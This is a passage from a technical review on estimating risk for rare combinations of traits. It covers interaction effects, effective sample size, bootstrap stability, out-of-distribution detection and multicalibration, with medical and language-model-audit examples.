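In the real ratings, the two methods agreed on only about nine pairs per model. Gender identity combined with sexual orientation produced the largest interactions in every model, but even these were small. A typical model rated a queer transgender person 0.28 points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale than the two labels' separate effects predicted. Rewording the prompts weakened or removed that difference in most models, and only about half of all flagged pairs reappeared in a new sample of people.

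The result for caste bears most directly on joint rarity. The main test left out 47 combinations of caste and class because each had fewer than 50 people, and no pair involving caste stood out in more than 4 of the 13 open models. The researchers then took individual descriptions and changed only the caste and class labels, from Brahmin to Dalit and from rich to poor working class, separately and together. This test found an interaction in 12 of the 13 models, about as large as the one for gender identity and orientation. The main test had missed it because the combinations where it occurs had too few people to be included.

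Such a test is easy to run on a language model because a researcher can write as many descriptions of a rare combination as needed, whereas a medical researcher can't give patients a second disease to observe the effect.

The audit has other limits. It covers pairs but not triples, and some of its invented people have contradictory labels, such as a man described as lesbian. Rounding the answers also creates spurious interactions. If a hidden score of 2.2 rises by 0.2 for each of two traits, either trait alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, while both give 2.6, which rounds to 3. On rounded data with no planted interactions, the new method falsely flagged an interaction in 20% of data sets, or 40% under the stricter count the researchers had preregistered. The 3.0% describes the models' ratings of invented people, for whom no true score exists, and is not an estimate of how often diseases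 interact.

### Interactions in medical records

Medical evidence on interactions is mixed, partly because many studies measure something else. In 2018, Silber and colleagues listed 576 "qualifying comorbidity sets" for older Americans having surgery. Each set more than doubled the odds of dying within 30 days compared with a reference population. *A Novel Mobile App to Identify Patients With Multimorbidity*, which describes software based on the list, presents the sets as a way to account for interactions between illnesses.

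Doubled odds do not establish an interaction, however. Two illnesses that each multiply the odds by 1.5 will together multiply them by 2.25 with no interaction in log-odds, and three that each multiply them by 1.3 will reach 2.2. Two of the 576 sets contain only one illness, so they cannot involve an interaction between illnesses. The list is useful for finding patients in danger, but it has the same weakness as the usual criterion in language model audits, because it compares a combination with a reference group and not with the sum of its parts' separate effects. *Long-term disease interactions amongst surgical patients* found a fivefold range in the risk of death among pairs of diseases, which shows that counting diseases is a poor guide to risk. But a range that wide could arise without interactions, because some diseases are far deadlier than others.

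Studies that test for interactions directly have reached different conclusions. *Multiple Organ Dysfunction Interactions in Critically Ill Children* found statistically significant interactions for death between several pairs of failing organs. Among children with both liver and cardiovascular failure, 35.9% died, but that figure includes the separate danger of each failure, so it doesn't measure the size of the interaction. *Multimorbidity trajectories and their sex-specific impacts on risk of mortality and re-hospitalisation* found no significant positive interactions among patients' past diagnoses for death within a year or for return to hospital. In the UK general practice study, people with a history of both heart attack and stroke died less often than multiplying the separate risks would predict. Results for costs also vary. The Medicare payments rose faster than the number of illnesses,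 while the German insurance claims showed both extra costs and savings.

The interaction between nitrates and sildenafil (Viagra) is much clearer. Nitrates, which treat chest pain, make the body produce more of a substance that relaxes blood vessels, and sildenafil blocks the enzyme that breaks that substance down. Each drug alone usually lowers blood pressure modestly, but together they can cause a sudden and dangerous drop. A model trained on patients who took only one of the two drugs would have no examples of that drop to learn from. Sildenafil's US label has ruled out the combination since its approval in 1998, based on knowledge of how the drugs work and tests of the two together, without needing data from a large number of patients who had taken both.

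### What theory guarantees for new combinations

In machine learning, compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The simplest guarantee of it applies when the effects of traits add, because the risks in three groups then determine the risk in the fourth. If the risk is 10% with trait A alone, 10% with trait B alone and 5% with neither, the risk with both is 10% + 10% − 5% = 15%.

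*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to image classifiers. In its main example, the training photographs show water birds on water and land birds on both land and water, but no water birds on land. The method can still learn to recognize the missing group if each trait contributes its own separate term to the log-probability of an image, the link between traits and images stays the same, and the model has perfectly learned the groups it saw. Six traits with five values each give 15,625 combinations. By the paper's formula, about 860 of these drawn at random are enough to determine the rest with at least 90% probability, but patients are not spread at random over the possible combinations.

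They also prove that their guarantee has a limit. Suppose the table contained only patients with exactly one condition, each at 10% risk. Even if effects add perfectly, the risk with both conditions is 20% minus the base risk, which the table doesn't show, so the answer could be 10%, 15% or 20%. Adding patients with neither condition would reveal the base risk. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) shows a similar effect in neural networks trained on artificial facts. Where the training facts left a rule ambiguous, networks given one additional linking fact correctly answered between 77% and 100% of the combinations kept out of training, depending on the task's depth. Networks without that fact correctly answered 3% to 11%.

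Real training data are noisy, and the mix of cases changes between training and use. In *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, Dong and Ma (2022) allow the effect of each trait to be any curve, as long as the effects add. They prove that such a model can extrapolate to new combinations if the frequency of each trait stays roughly the same and the traits' covariance is well-conditioned. The covariance condition fails when one trait nearly determines another. If almost everyone with A also had B, the model could not learn their separate effects from the data. *Engression* (2023) notes that the result concerns average performance over the new mix of cases. The model could have a large error on a cell that makes up 0.04% of that mix, and the average would barely change.

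Structures other than addition also allow extrapolation. *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (2023) gives guarantees for outcomes calculated by assigning a list of numbers to each of two features' values, multiplying the matching entries, and summing the products. Multiplying relative risks is a simple case. But this broader family can fit any value in the fourth cell of a two-by-two table, so it helps only when the features have many values and the data contain enough of their combinations.

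*Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives a condition closer to how a doctor might reason. A new combination is predictable if, for each hidden process behind the outcome, some combination in the data already covers the full range of inputs that process would receive in the new one. Diseases that affect separate organs could meet this condition, but two drugs that compete for one enzyme would not, because no patient in the data shows how that enzyme behaves when both are present.

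The results above concern when a correct answer is possible. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) examines what a model will actually predict. It analyses kernel models, which predict from a new case's similarity to the training cases, and assumes that similarity depends only on how many traits two cases share. For a pair of traits in the training data, the model adds a value for each trait and a value for the pair. For a new pair, it has no pair value, so it adds only the two trait values, whether or not the traits' effects add in the real world. A new set of three traits is easier if the training data include its pairs, because the model can use their pair values. Convolutional networks and vision transformers, two common kinds of image model, behaved in much the same way on the tasks tested.

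Even when the traits' true effects add, these models can get the sum wrong. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe a "memorization leak", in which a model attributes part of the outcome to particular combinations in the training data, so its prediction for a new combination leaves that part out. A "shortcut bias" arises when a model relies on a trait that happened to correlate with the outcome in the training data.

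Tests on larger networks partly support the idea that networks treat traits separately. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) found in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that three families of image models represent concepts partly as separate components that add together, and that models with more of this structure did better on unseen combinations. But a good score doesn't prove that a model has learned how parts combine. In *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) trained networks on four combinations of shape, colour and movement and tested them on four others. One network was nearly perfect on one task, and the researchers traced its success to an assumption they had built into its design. Likewise, a logistic regression that predicts correctly for a new pair of diseases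 may have succeeded only because it assumes that log-odds add, and they happened to add for that pair.

### How far to trust addition

Adding the effects of individual traits works well for most of the combinations that researchers have been able to test. Only 3.0% of pairs in the language model audit clearly departed from addition, and the study of past diagnoses found no significant positive interactions. If most rare pairs behave the same way, a model that adds effects will usually predict them well, and refusing to predict for all of them would withhold many accurate answers.

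However, these findings come from combinations with enough cases to test. *Relationship between multimorbidity, demographic factors and mortality*, a study using the UK Biobank health database, estimated the death risk for pairs among 24 long-term conditions. It reported on 75 of the 276 possible pairs and excluded the rest because each had fewer than 20 observations. It covered 43 of the 2,024 possible sets of three. Finding no significant interaction in a small group also doesn't mean that effects add there, as the calculation with four patients shows.

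Rare pairs may also differ from common ones in ways that affect predictions. For example, some drug pairs are rare in medical records because doctors know they interact dangerously and avoid prescribing them together. A success rate for common pairs could therefore overstate the rate for rare ones.

The right conclusion about the new patient therefore depends heavily on what someone knew before looking at the table. Suppose 3% of rare pairs have an interaction that raises the risk of a fall to 40%, while the risk for the rest is 19%. Two falls among the four patients would be 2.4 times as likely at 40% as at 19%. They would raise the probability of an interaction from 3% to only 7%. A pharmacist who knows that both medicines lower blood pressure might start at 50%, and the same two falls would raise that to 71%.

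## How much data supports one prediction

Support is the amount of training evidence that bears on one prediction. If a model simply predicts each cell's average, the number of matching patients is a good measure of support. That number is four for the patient with conditions A and B. Most models also learn from patients who match only partly, so a measure of support has to give those patients some weight.

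*Effective sample size* (Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure of how much data supports a medical risk model's prediction for one patient. The measure, called effective sample size or n\*, is the number of identical patients whose average outcome would be as certain as the model's prediction.

### Deriving the formula

The derivation is shortest for linear regression, which predicts an outcome by adding up weighted traits. Let X be the training table, with one row per patient, a column of 1s for the base risk and a column for each trait, and let x be the new patient's row. In linear regression, we assume that the outcomes of every kind of patient have the same variance, σ², around that kind's average.

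1. Training sets the weights to b = (X′X)⁻¹X′y, where y is the list of outcomes. If the same patients could live through the year many times, the weights would vary from one run to the next with covariance σ²(X′X)⁻¹.
2. The prediction is x′b, so its variance is σ² × x′(X′X)⁻¹x.
3. The average outcome of n* separate patients with the new patient's traits has variance σ²/n*.

Setting the two variances equal and cancelling σ² gives:

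n* = 1 / (x′(X′X)⁻¹x)

In linear regression, n* depends on which patients are in the table but not on their outcomes, which do not appear in this formula. The leverage of a patient is x′(X′X)⁻¹x, and the leverages of all the training patients add up to the number of weights in the model. The harmonic mean of n* across those patients is therefore the number of patients divided by the number of weights. For the invented table and a model with three weights (the base risk, the effect of A and the effect of B), this mean is 10,000/3, or about 3,333.

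### 101 patients or four

The entries of X′X in that formula are patient counts: 10,000 in all, 200 with A, 200 with B and four with both. For the new patient, x is (1, 1, 1), the leverage is 0.0099, and n* is about 101. Adding an interaction term, a fourth weight that applies only to people with both conditions, raises the leverage to 0.25 and lowers n* to four.

| Conditions | Patients in the table | n* without an interaction term | n* with an interaction term |
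|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9,604 | 9,608 | 9,604 |
| A only | 196 | 200 | 196 |
| B only | 196 | 200 | 196 |
| Both | 4 | 101 | 4 |

The 101 can be calculated by first leaving out the four patients with both conditions. The model would then estimate the average for that group by adding the average for A only to the average for B only and subtracting the average for neither. The variance of that estimate is σ²(1/196 + 1/196 + 1/9,604), about the same as for an average of 97 patients. Adding the four patients back brings the total to 101.

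So 97 of the 101 are informative only if the effects of A and B are additive. If the drugs for A and B interfere with each other and the true risk is 60%, n* is still 101. Deleting all four patients with both conditions would lower it only to 97, and hardly anyone would notice from that drop that the combination was missing.

Thomassen and colleagues define n* on the assumption that the model is correct, and they consider it debatable whether n* can be compared between models. The comparison is useful here because the two models differ only in the interaction term, so the gap between 101 and 4 is due to the assumption that there is no interaction. But a higher n* is no reason to prefer a model. A model that ignored both conditions would have an n* of 10,000, but it would predict the same 10.4% risk for everybody.

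There is a middle course between ruling out an interaction and knowing nothing about it. Suppose that interactions between conditions like these are zero on average, with a standard deviation of τ. Doubt about the interaction then adds τ² to the variance of the estimate from the other cells, which makes those cells worth σ²/(σ²/97 + τ²) patients. With a risk near 30%, σ² is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Adding the four patients who have both conditions gives:

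| Standard deviation of interactions | n* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 101 |
| 5 percentage points | 49 |
| 10 percentage points | 21 |
| 20 percentage points | 9 |

Adding more patients with only one condition helps little. If τ is 10 percentage points, even an unlimited number of them would provide only as much information as 0.21/0.01 = 21 patients with both. The value of τ has to come from studies of other pairs or from pharmacology.

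### Risks close to 0% or 100%

For logistic regression, which adds log-odds, the formula is approximate:

n* ≈ 1 / (x′Cov(b)x × p(1 − p))

Here Cov(b) is the covariance of the weights and p is the predicted risk. For the patient with A and B, a logistic model without an interaction term gives an n* of about 71.

n* grows without limit as the predicted risk approaches 0% or 100%, because p(1 − p) approaches zero. Suppose the standard error of a patient's log-odds is 0.2. If the predicted risk is 50%, n* is 1/(0.04 × 0.25) = 100. If it is 1%, n* is about 2,500. The larger n* makes some sense, because the same error in log-odds could move a 50% risk anywhere between 40% and 60%, but a 1% risk only between 0.7% and 1.5%.

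n* still has a serious drawback as a measure of familiarity, because it can fall as a patient's traits become more extreme and then rise again as the predicted risk nears zero. A patient with a very unusual set of protective traits could have a tiny predicted risk and an enormous n*, even though the training data included nobody similar.

### Heart-attack patients in shock

Thomassen and colleagues tried the measure on records from GUSTO, a large trial of treatments for heart attacks. In a subset of 1,214 patients, 76 died within 30 days. Only 28 patients reached hospital in shock, a state in which the body's organs receive too little blood.

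With age and shock as the only traits, linear regression gave the patients in shock an n* between 25.2 and 28.0. A prediction for one of them rests on about 28 patients, so citing a study of 1,214 patients would mislead that patient. Logistic regression gave a wider range of 22.1 to 55.7. It also gave an n* above 1,214 to some of the youngest patients, whose risk of death was close to zero.

Leaving shock out of the model would sharply raise n* for those 28 patients but worsen the predictions, because shock strongly predicts death. Adding a rare trait makes predictions for the people who have it more accurate but less certain.

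A larger sample helps, but not for every patient. In the 23,034 American records, a published model with seven predictors gave five patients an n* below 30, and one with 15 predictors did so for 16.

### The same patients under five kinds of model

Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, extended the measure to any model that predicts the risk of a yes-or-no outcome. They divide the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p), by the variance of the predicted risk. Few machine learning models have a formula for the second variance, so the researchers estimate it by simulation. They keep every patient's traits, generate new outcomes at random from the fitted model's predicted risks, retrain the model on those outcomes, and repeat this 200 times. They then calculate the variance of each patient's 200 predictions.

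They applied five kinds of model to the 23,034 American patients, each with the same 15 candidate predictors. Elastic net is a regression that shrinks its weights towards zero, while XGBoost and random forests combine many decision trees.

| Model | Lowest n* | Median n* | Highest n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 12 | 2,532 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net | 59 | 1,930 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost | 3 | 353 | 2,595 |
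| Neural network | 2 | 193 | 942 |
| Random forest | 1 | 4 | 1,643 |

All five models ranked patients by risk about equally well in a separate group of 17,796. Accuracy over a whole group therefore doesn't indicate how many patients support a typical prediction, which was 2,532 under one model and four under another. Some of this difference comes from settings, since the researchers left the random forest on its defaults.

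Logistic regression has a higher n* than tree-based models and neural networks because it assumes a simple formula, not because it had more evidence. The formula included only one interaction, between age and a measure of heart failure. The more flexible models can find other interactions, so they depend more on small groups of patients, and their predictions vary more.

Simulating outcomes from the fitted model also assumes that the model is right. If an additive model puts the risk for A and B at 30%, then 30% of the simulated patients with both conditions go to hospital, and the simulated data leave out any real interaction between the conditions. The alternative is to resample the real patients, but in the researchers' tests this gave n* values that were much too high for random forests and too low for neural networks.

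Thomassen and colleagues suggest telling a patient that a prediction is effectively based on a certain number of people with similar age and other conditions. They expect that the patient might then ask whether any of those people were women. A patient with A and B might ask how many of the 101 people had both conditions, and the answer would be four.

### Retraining on resampled patients

Researchers can express uncertainty as how far a prediction moves when the training sample changes, instead of as a number of patients. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, call this movement instability. They simulated a population in which half of people have the outcome, drew 1,000 samples of 100 people, and trained a model on each. The average prediction over the whole population was between 42% and 58% for 95%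 of the models, but predictions for one person with a true risk of about 50% ranged from 14% to 85%. Even with 5,000 people in each sample, predictions for such a person varied by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

A developer with only one data set can imitate this with the bootstrap, which creates a new table by drawing as many records as the original contains and putting each one back after drawing it. Some patients therefore appear several times and others not at all. The developer then redoes every step of building the model on the new table, repeats both the drawing and the model building at least 200 times, and compares the resulting predictions for each original patient.

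Riley and Collins did this with the GUSTO records. With all 40,830 patients and seven predictors, predictions from the retrained models differed from the original ones by an average of 0.27 percentage points, and by no more than about 2 points for any patient. With a random sample of 300 patients, the average difference was 3 points and the maximum was 17. A patient whose original estimate was 50% could get an estimate anywhere from 10% to 80% from a retrained model.

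The average difference also depended on the method. With 752 patients, it was 4.7 points for a random forest on its default settings and 1.9 when the researchers limited each tree to three levels. The lower figure matched the result for a lasso regression, which shrinks weights and drops some predictors. Under the lasso, patients with an original estimate of 40% typically had a range from 20% to 60%, which corresponds to an n* of about 23.

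Resampling the table would change the risk predicted for the invented patient with A and B much more if the prediction copies the cell's average than if it is additive. About 2% of the resampled tables would contain nobody with both conditions. In another 23%, everyone with both conditions would have the same outcome, so the cell's average would give a risk of exactly 0% or 100%. The additive prediction would nearly always stay between 23% and 38%.

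The copied average is unstable because it rests on four patients. The additive prediction can be stable and still be wrong, since every retrained model leaves out the same interaction. If the true risk is 60%, the additive model will be wrong by a similar amount almost every time.

### Intervals for rare combinations

The bootstrap also provides an interval for each patient. In their paper on the uncertainty of risk estimates, Riley and colleagues trained a model on 500 of the GUSTO patients, and one person had an estimated 24% risk of death with a 95% interval from 8% to 58%. Accounting for uncertainty can also change the estimate. In another of their examples, a man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The model's equation gave 5.1%, but the average over the bootstrap models was 4.7%, which would lead him to decline the biopsy.

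Researchers can also calculate such intervals before collecting any data. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, start from the variance of a patient's log-odds in logistic regression:

variance = x I⁻¹ x′ / n

Here n is the number of patients in the planned study, and I is the average amount of information that one patient provides about the weights. This average depends on how common each combination of traits is and on the assumed risks. The 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the predicted log-odds to 1.96 above, with both ends converted back to risks.

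The main example is an existing model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three yes-or-no signs: loss of feeling in the foot, a missing foot pulse, and a previous ulcer or amputation. A standard calculation gives a recommended minimum of 453 participants, enough to estimate the overall risk precisely and limit overfitting. With that number, the average interval is 8 percentage points wide, but the interval for people with all three signs runs from 28% to 70%. The same equation gives the other figures below, for these people and for those with the rarest combination.

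| | Missing pulse and previous ulcer, feeling intact | All three signs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Expected number among 453 | 5 | 10 |
| Predicted risk within two years | 24% | 49% |
| n* without interactions | 18 | 20 |
| 95% interval without interactions | 10% to 48% | 28% to 70% |
| 95% interval allowing every interaction | 4% to 69% | 21% to 77% |

(The paper's text attributes the 49% risk to the people in the left-hand column, but its equation gives them 24%.) The people with all three signs have the widest interval, even though another combination is rarer, because the same error in log-odds changes a risk near 50% more than it changes a lower one.

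The study would need 9,126 participants to narrow every interval to 10 percentage points. Riley and colleagues argue that this may be unnecessary. If doctors offer preventive treatment at a risk of 6%, both intervals calculated without interactions lie entirely above the threshold, and more precision would not change the decision. If the threshold is 20%, the decision for people with the rarest combination is much less certain, because about a third of the uncertainty around their estimate falls below it. Allowing for interactions weakens even the conclusion about the 6% threshold, because the lower end of this group's interval drops to 4%.

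Leaving a trait out of a model can also hide how little data supports a prediction. In a second example, the researchers planned a model of kidney injury in intensive care, where 72% of patients were White and 2% were Asian. With 511 patients and ethnicity left out, the average interval was 17 percentage points wide for both groups. With 795 patients and ethnicity included, it was 13 points wide for White patients and 35 for Asian patients. The narrower interval for Asian patients in the smaller study came from assuming that ethnicity made no difference to risk once the other predictors were known.

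*A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) is the most general version of this work. It covers any type of model and lists n* among its possible measures of uncertainty. The framework compares a model trained on limited data with a "true model", defined as the one the same method would produce from unlimited data with the same predictors. If the method leaves out interactions, the "true model" does too. A planned study can therefore meet every target in the framework and still give the wrong risk for a rare pair of traits.

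### Distrust and unreliability scores

Another approach is to ask whether a new case resembles the training data at all. Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022), in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, attach the warning to the data set, so that it is the same whichever model someone trains on it. They estimate two probabilities for a new case: Pₒ, that it is an outlier, and Pᵤ, that it lies in a region where similar past cases had different outcomes. Treating the two as independent, they combine them in two ways:

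strong distrust = Pₒ × Pᵤ

weak distrust = Pₒ + Pᵤ − Pₒ × Pᵤ

Strong distrust is high only when both problems are present, and weak distrust is high when either is.

To estimate Pₒ, their method measures the distance from the new case to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training data. It then finds r, the share of training cases whose own k-th nearest neighbour is at most that far away. The user supplies a guess at the share of outliers in the data and σ, the uncertainty of that guess. If μ is 1 minus the guessed share, Pₒ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below (r − μ)/σ.

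One of their examples happens to show joint rarity. Each of the ten training cases has two measurements between 0 and 1, and cases that are high on one tend to be low on the other. The new case has values of 0.81 and 0.76. Each value is within the observed range, so checking the columns separately would find nothing unusual, but no training case is that high on both. The new case's second-nearest neighbour is 0.286 away, a greater distance than for nine of the ten training cases, so r is 0.9. With a guess of 20% outliers and a σ of 10%, Pₒ is 84%.

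This works less well as the number of columns grows. The typical training case in the example is 0.183 from its second-nearest neighbour, so the new case is 1.6 times as isolated. If 20 more columns each put a difference of 0.1 between neighbours, the distances become 0.53 for the new case and 0.48 for the typical one, and the new case is only 1.1 times as isolated. Ordinary variation between patients could easily hide that difference. A medical record can have hundreds of columns, and unless someone gives A and B extra weight, a mismatch on B counts no more than a mismatch on any other yes-or-no trait.

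A table with only a few yes-or-no columns has the opposite problem. In the invented table, nearly everyone has many identical neighbours at a distance of zero. The formula for r includes ties, so even a patient with neither condition gets an r of 99.96%, compared with 100% for the patient with both. Counting the matching rows would be simpler and separate the two patients clearly.

Pᵤ is also hard to interpret in medicine, where people with the same traits often have different outcomes by chance. In a cell of 3,000 patients with a 30% risk, outcomes vary widely even though the risk is well known, so weak distrust would be high for all of them. Strong distrust can be low for the patients who most need a warning. If none of the four patients with both conditions falls, which can happen even when the true risk is high, a Pᵤ based only on those four is zero, and so is strong distrust.

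Shahbazi and Asudeh report that models made more errors on cases with higher distrust values, across several data sets and types of model. This supports using distrust values as a general warning. But the result is an average over many kinds of unusual case, so it doesn't show how well the values work for new combinations of common traits.

Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, wanted a score that a hospital could use without access to the training records. They summarize the patients who died and those who survived with two statistical distributions, and use these to build a second risk estimate. The unreliability score is the gap between the two estimates:

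U = |P(death given the predicted risk) − predicted risk|

They tested U on an established score for the risk of death within six months of a heart attack or similar emergency, using records from 29,286 patients. For the 1% of predictions with the highest U, the score underestimated the risk of death, made larger errors and was worse at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived. They caution that a low U does not mean a prediction is accurate.

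The formula is also limited because it uses the patient's traits only through the predicted risk. Two patients with a predicted risk of 30% get the same U, even if one has a common set of traits and the other is one of four people with both A and B. In effect, the score finds levels of predicted risk at which the model is miscalibrated. Myers and colleagues also give an earlier form of the score that compares the two estimates for a patient's actual traits. That form could respond to an unusual pair of traits, but four patients would barely affect the distributions it uses.

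For comparison, they tested an older measure called the trust score, which does use the patient's own traits. It compares the patient's distance from past patients who had the predicted outcome with the patient's distance from those who had the other outcome. The 1% of predictions with the lowest trust scores had errors similar to the rest. For a model of stroke risk, the predictions with the lowest scores had smaller errors than the others, though that test included only 85 strokes.

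A more direct local check is how well the model predicted outcomes for past patients with the same profile. According to Myers and colleagues, some neural networks come with checks for both whether there are enough training cases near a new patient and whether the model performed poorly on them. This is a good test for a common profile, but only four earlier patients match the patient with A and B. The additive model expected 1.2 hospital stays among those four, and there were two. If the model is right, two or more would occur 35% of the time, so the check would not reveal a problem.

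### New combinations of familiar parts

Most research on unfamiliar cases concerns images, where the task is called out-of-distribution detection. A detector scores each image and flags those that seem unlike the training data. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a new combination of familiar parts can get past the usual methods. Some detectors condense the whole image into one summary, in which a few striking features dominate and the relations between parts get lost. Others examine small patches one at a time, so if each patch looks familiar, the score doesn't reflect that the patches do not belong together.

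Their example is a detector trained on baskets and then shown a cup. It can miss that the cup is new because both objects have a body and a handle, and these parts look similar. A medical detector that checks one column at a time would miss the patient with A and B in the same way. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh found that image models partly represent concepts as components that add together. This suggests another reason a detector could miss a new combination, since a new pair of familiar concepts may produce a representation made entirely of familiar components.

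Liu and colleagues use a language model to list the parts of each known object, then locate those parts in the image and calculate two scores. One measures whether each part looks like the parts of known objects. The other compares the arrangement of the parts with a small set of normal examples and rises when the parts do not fit together. The final score is a weighted sum of the two. In a test on similar-looking bird species, the method let about 55% fewer unfamiliar images pass as familiar. But telling similar birds apart depends largely on how their parts look, so this result is weak evidence that the method detects new arrangements.

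*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) checks combinations more directly. Its method divides an image into regions and assigns each one to the most likely known category. It keeps a list of every combination of categories that appeared in the training images. It then scores a new image with one of three formulas, depending on whether the image has a single category, a combination on the list or a combination not on the list. For an image of a dog and a shark in the ocean, where the shark was not a known category, a standard model was 52.9% confident in its answer. The new method reduced this to 20.8%.

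The list separated familiar images from very different ones. The combination was on the list for 54.9% of the familiar test images and absent from it for 67.9% of images from a very different collection. Overall, the method improved the standard measure of detection over a strong recent method by 2.1 percentage points with one image model and 0.7 with another.

These tests mainly used images of things that were absent from the training categories. Given an image of a penguin, the software has to choose the nearest training categories, and may label one region as a seabird and another as a camel. The odd combination is a sign that the object itself is new. For a patient with A and B, however, both conditions are known, and both entries in the record can be correct. The results therefore don't establish how well the method would detect a new combination of known things.

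Part of the idea carries over easily to medical records. The hardest step with images is finding the separate parts, but a medical table already lists them in columns, so checking for a combination only takes a count. However, Dai and colleagues check only whether a combination ever appeared in training, which would work badly for patients. One earlier case would make the combination of A and B familiar, and there are four such cases. As with the maximal uncovered patterns described earlier, a count for records needs a minimum number of cases and a short list of relevant traits.

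Checks on how an object's parts are arranged are harder to apply to patients. A handle in the wrong place is evidence that an object is not a basket, but a patient can have two diseases at once. Rejecting an unfamiliar image also counts as success for an image detector, but a patient with an unfamiliar combination of traits still needs treatment. Recognizing that the combination is unfamiliar doesn't settle whether the model should withhold its prediction.

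The work on effective sample size, instability and intervals used medical records, so there is good evidence that support varies greatly between patients. It is less clear whether low support identifies the predictions that are wrong. Thomassen and colleagues used simulations to test whether n* could be estimated accurately, not whether patients with a low n* got worse predictions. A direct test would remove every patient with a particular pair of common conditions from a large database, train a model on the rest, and then predict outcomes for the removed patients. Repeating this for hundreds of pairs would show whether low support identifies the pairs that the model gets wrong. None of the studies of medical models described here ran that test.

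## Calibration within subgroups and the limits of guarantees

Calibration compares predictions with outcomes, which a measure of support does not do. But an error that affects only people with a rare combination of traits barely changes an average over everybody.

In the serious fall example, a model that adds log-odds predicts a 19% risk for a patient with A and B, while the true risk is 40%. The prediction is 21 percentage points too low for the 4 patients in 10,000 who have both. If its predictions for everyone else are correct, the model's average calibration error is 21 × 0.0004 = 0.0084 percentage points.

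Checking only the patients who received the same prediction may not help either, because a model that uses more traits will predict 19% for many kinds of people. If 400 frail patients also have a predicted risk of 19%, and that prediction is correct for them, the expected fall rate among all 404 patients is 19.2%.

Errors in different subgroups can also cancel out in the overall average. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found an example in predictions of whether a language model had answered correctly. For one set of computer security questions, the average predicted chance of a correct answer was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But when the model's written reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The average prediction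 was about 76% for both groups.

### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) to expose such errors. They worried about models that neglect part of a population. For example, a bank's model could give everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan. That figure can be correct for the community as a whole but far too low for the members who would repay.

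Let pᵢ be person i's true probability of the outcome, given the recorded information, and let S be a group. For each value v that the model predicts, let S(v) be the members of S who receive that prediction. The model is α-calibrated on S if, after setting aside at most a share α of the group, every remaining S(v) satisfies:

|average of pᵢ over S(v) − v| ≤ α

A model is α-multicalibrated on a collection of groups if it is α-calibrated on every group in the collection. The groups can overlap, and the collection could include every group defined by up to four traits.

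A larger collection of groups gives a stronger guarantee, but if every person were a group, only perfect predictions would satisfy the definition. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require each group to make up at least a share γ of the population. The patients with both A and B can be included as a group only if γ is at most 0.04%. Including only the group with A and the group with B would not protect these patients. They are 4 of the 200 patients with A, or 2%, so with α at 5% the definition allows the model to be completely wrong about them.

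### Correcting one group at a time

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces a multicalibrated model:

1. Start with a prediction of 50% for everyone, or with the predictions of an existing model.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of width λ.
3. Choose a group and a bin, and find the group's members whose predictions fall in that bin. Skip them if they are less than a share αλ of the group.
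4. Use recorded outcomes to estimate these members' average risk, and compare it with their average prediction. A gap below α/2 needs no correction, and a gap above α always gets one. In between, the algorithm may do either.
5. To correct a gap, add it to each of these members' predictions, keeping the results between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until no group needs correcting in any bin. Then replace every prediction with the average prediction in its bin.

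Suppose α and λ are both 0.1 and the table has a million patients, including 400 with both conditions. The 20,000 patients with A all have predictions between 10% and 20%. Their average prediction is 10.2% and their average risk is 10.6%, so the algorithm doesn't change their predictions.

The algorithm then checks the group with both A and B. The average prediction is 19% and the true risk is 40%. Suppose the algorithm estimates that risk as 41%, since its estimate can be off by up to α/4, or 2.5 points. It then adds 22 points to all 400 predictions. On the next pass the gap is one point, which needs no correction. The sum of these patients' squared errors falls from 400 × 0.21² = 17.6 to 400 × 0.01² = 0.04.

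Every correction reduces the total squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the algorithm must eventually stop. For the same reason, improving calibration in subgroups need not make a model less accurate overall.

Because the algorithm checks the same outcomes many times, it can start to fit noise. To limit this, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues have each check return only "close enough" or a slightly noisy estimate, a technique from data privacy research.

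With the original table of 10,000, the correction would be based on only four outcomes. If none of the four patients fell, the prediction would drop from 19% to 0%, farther from the true risk of 40%. Replacing 19% with the observed rate would make the prediction worse 31% of the time. If the true risk were 19%, the replacement would always make the prediction worse, because four patients can only produce a rate of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

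The amount of data that the paper's guarantee requires grows in proportion to 1/γ^1.5, where γ is the minimum group size, so lowering that size from 2% to 0.04% multiplies the requirement by about 350. Adding more groups of the same minimum size increases the requirement much less, because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

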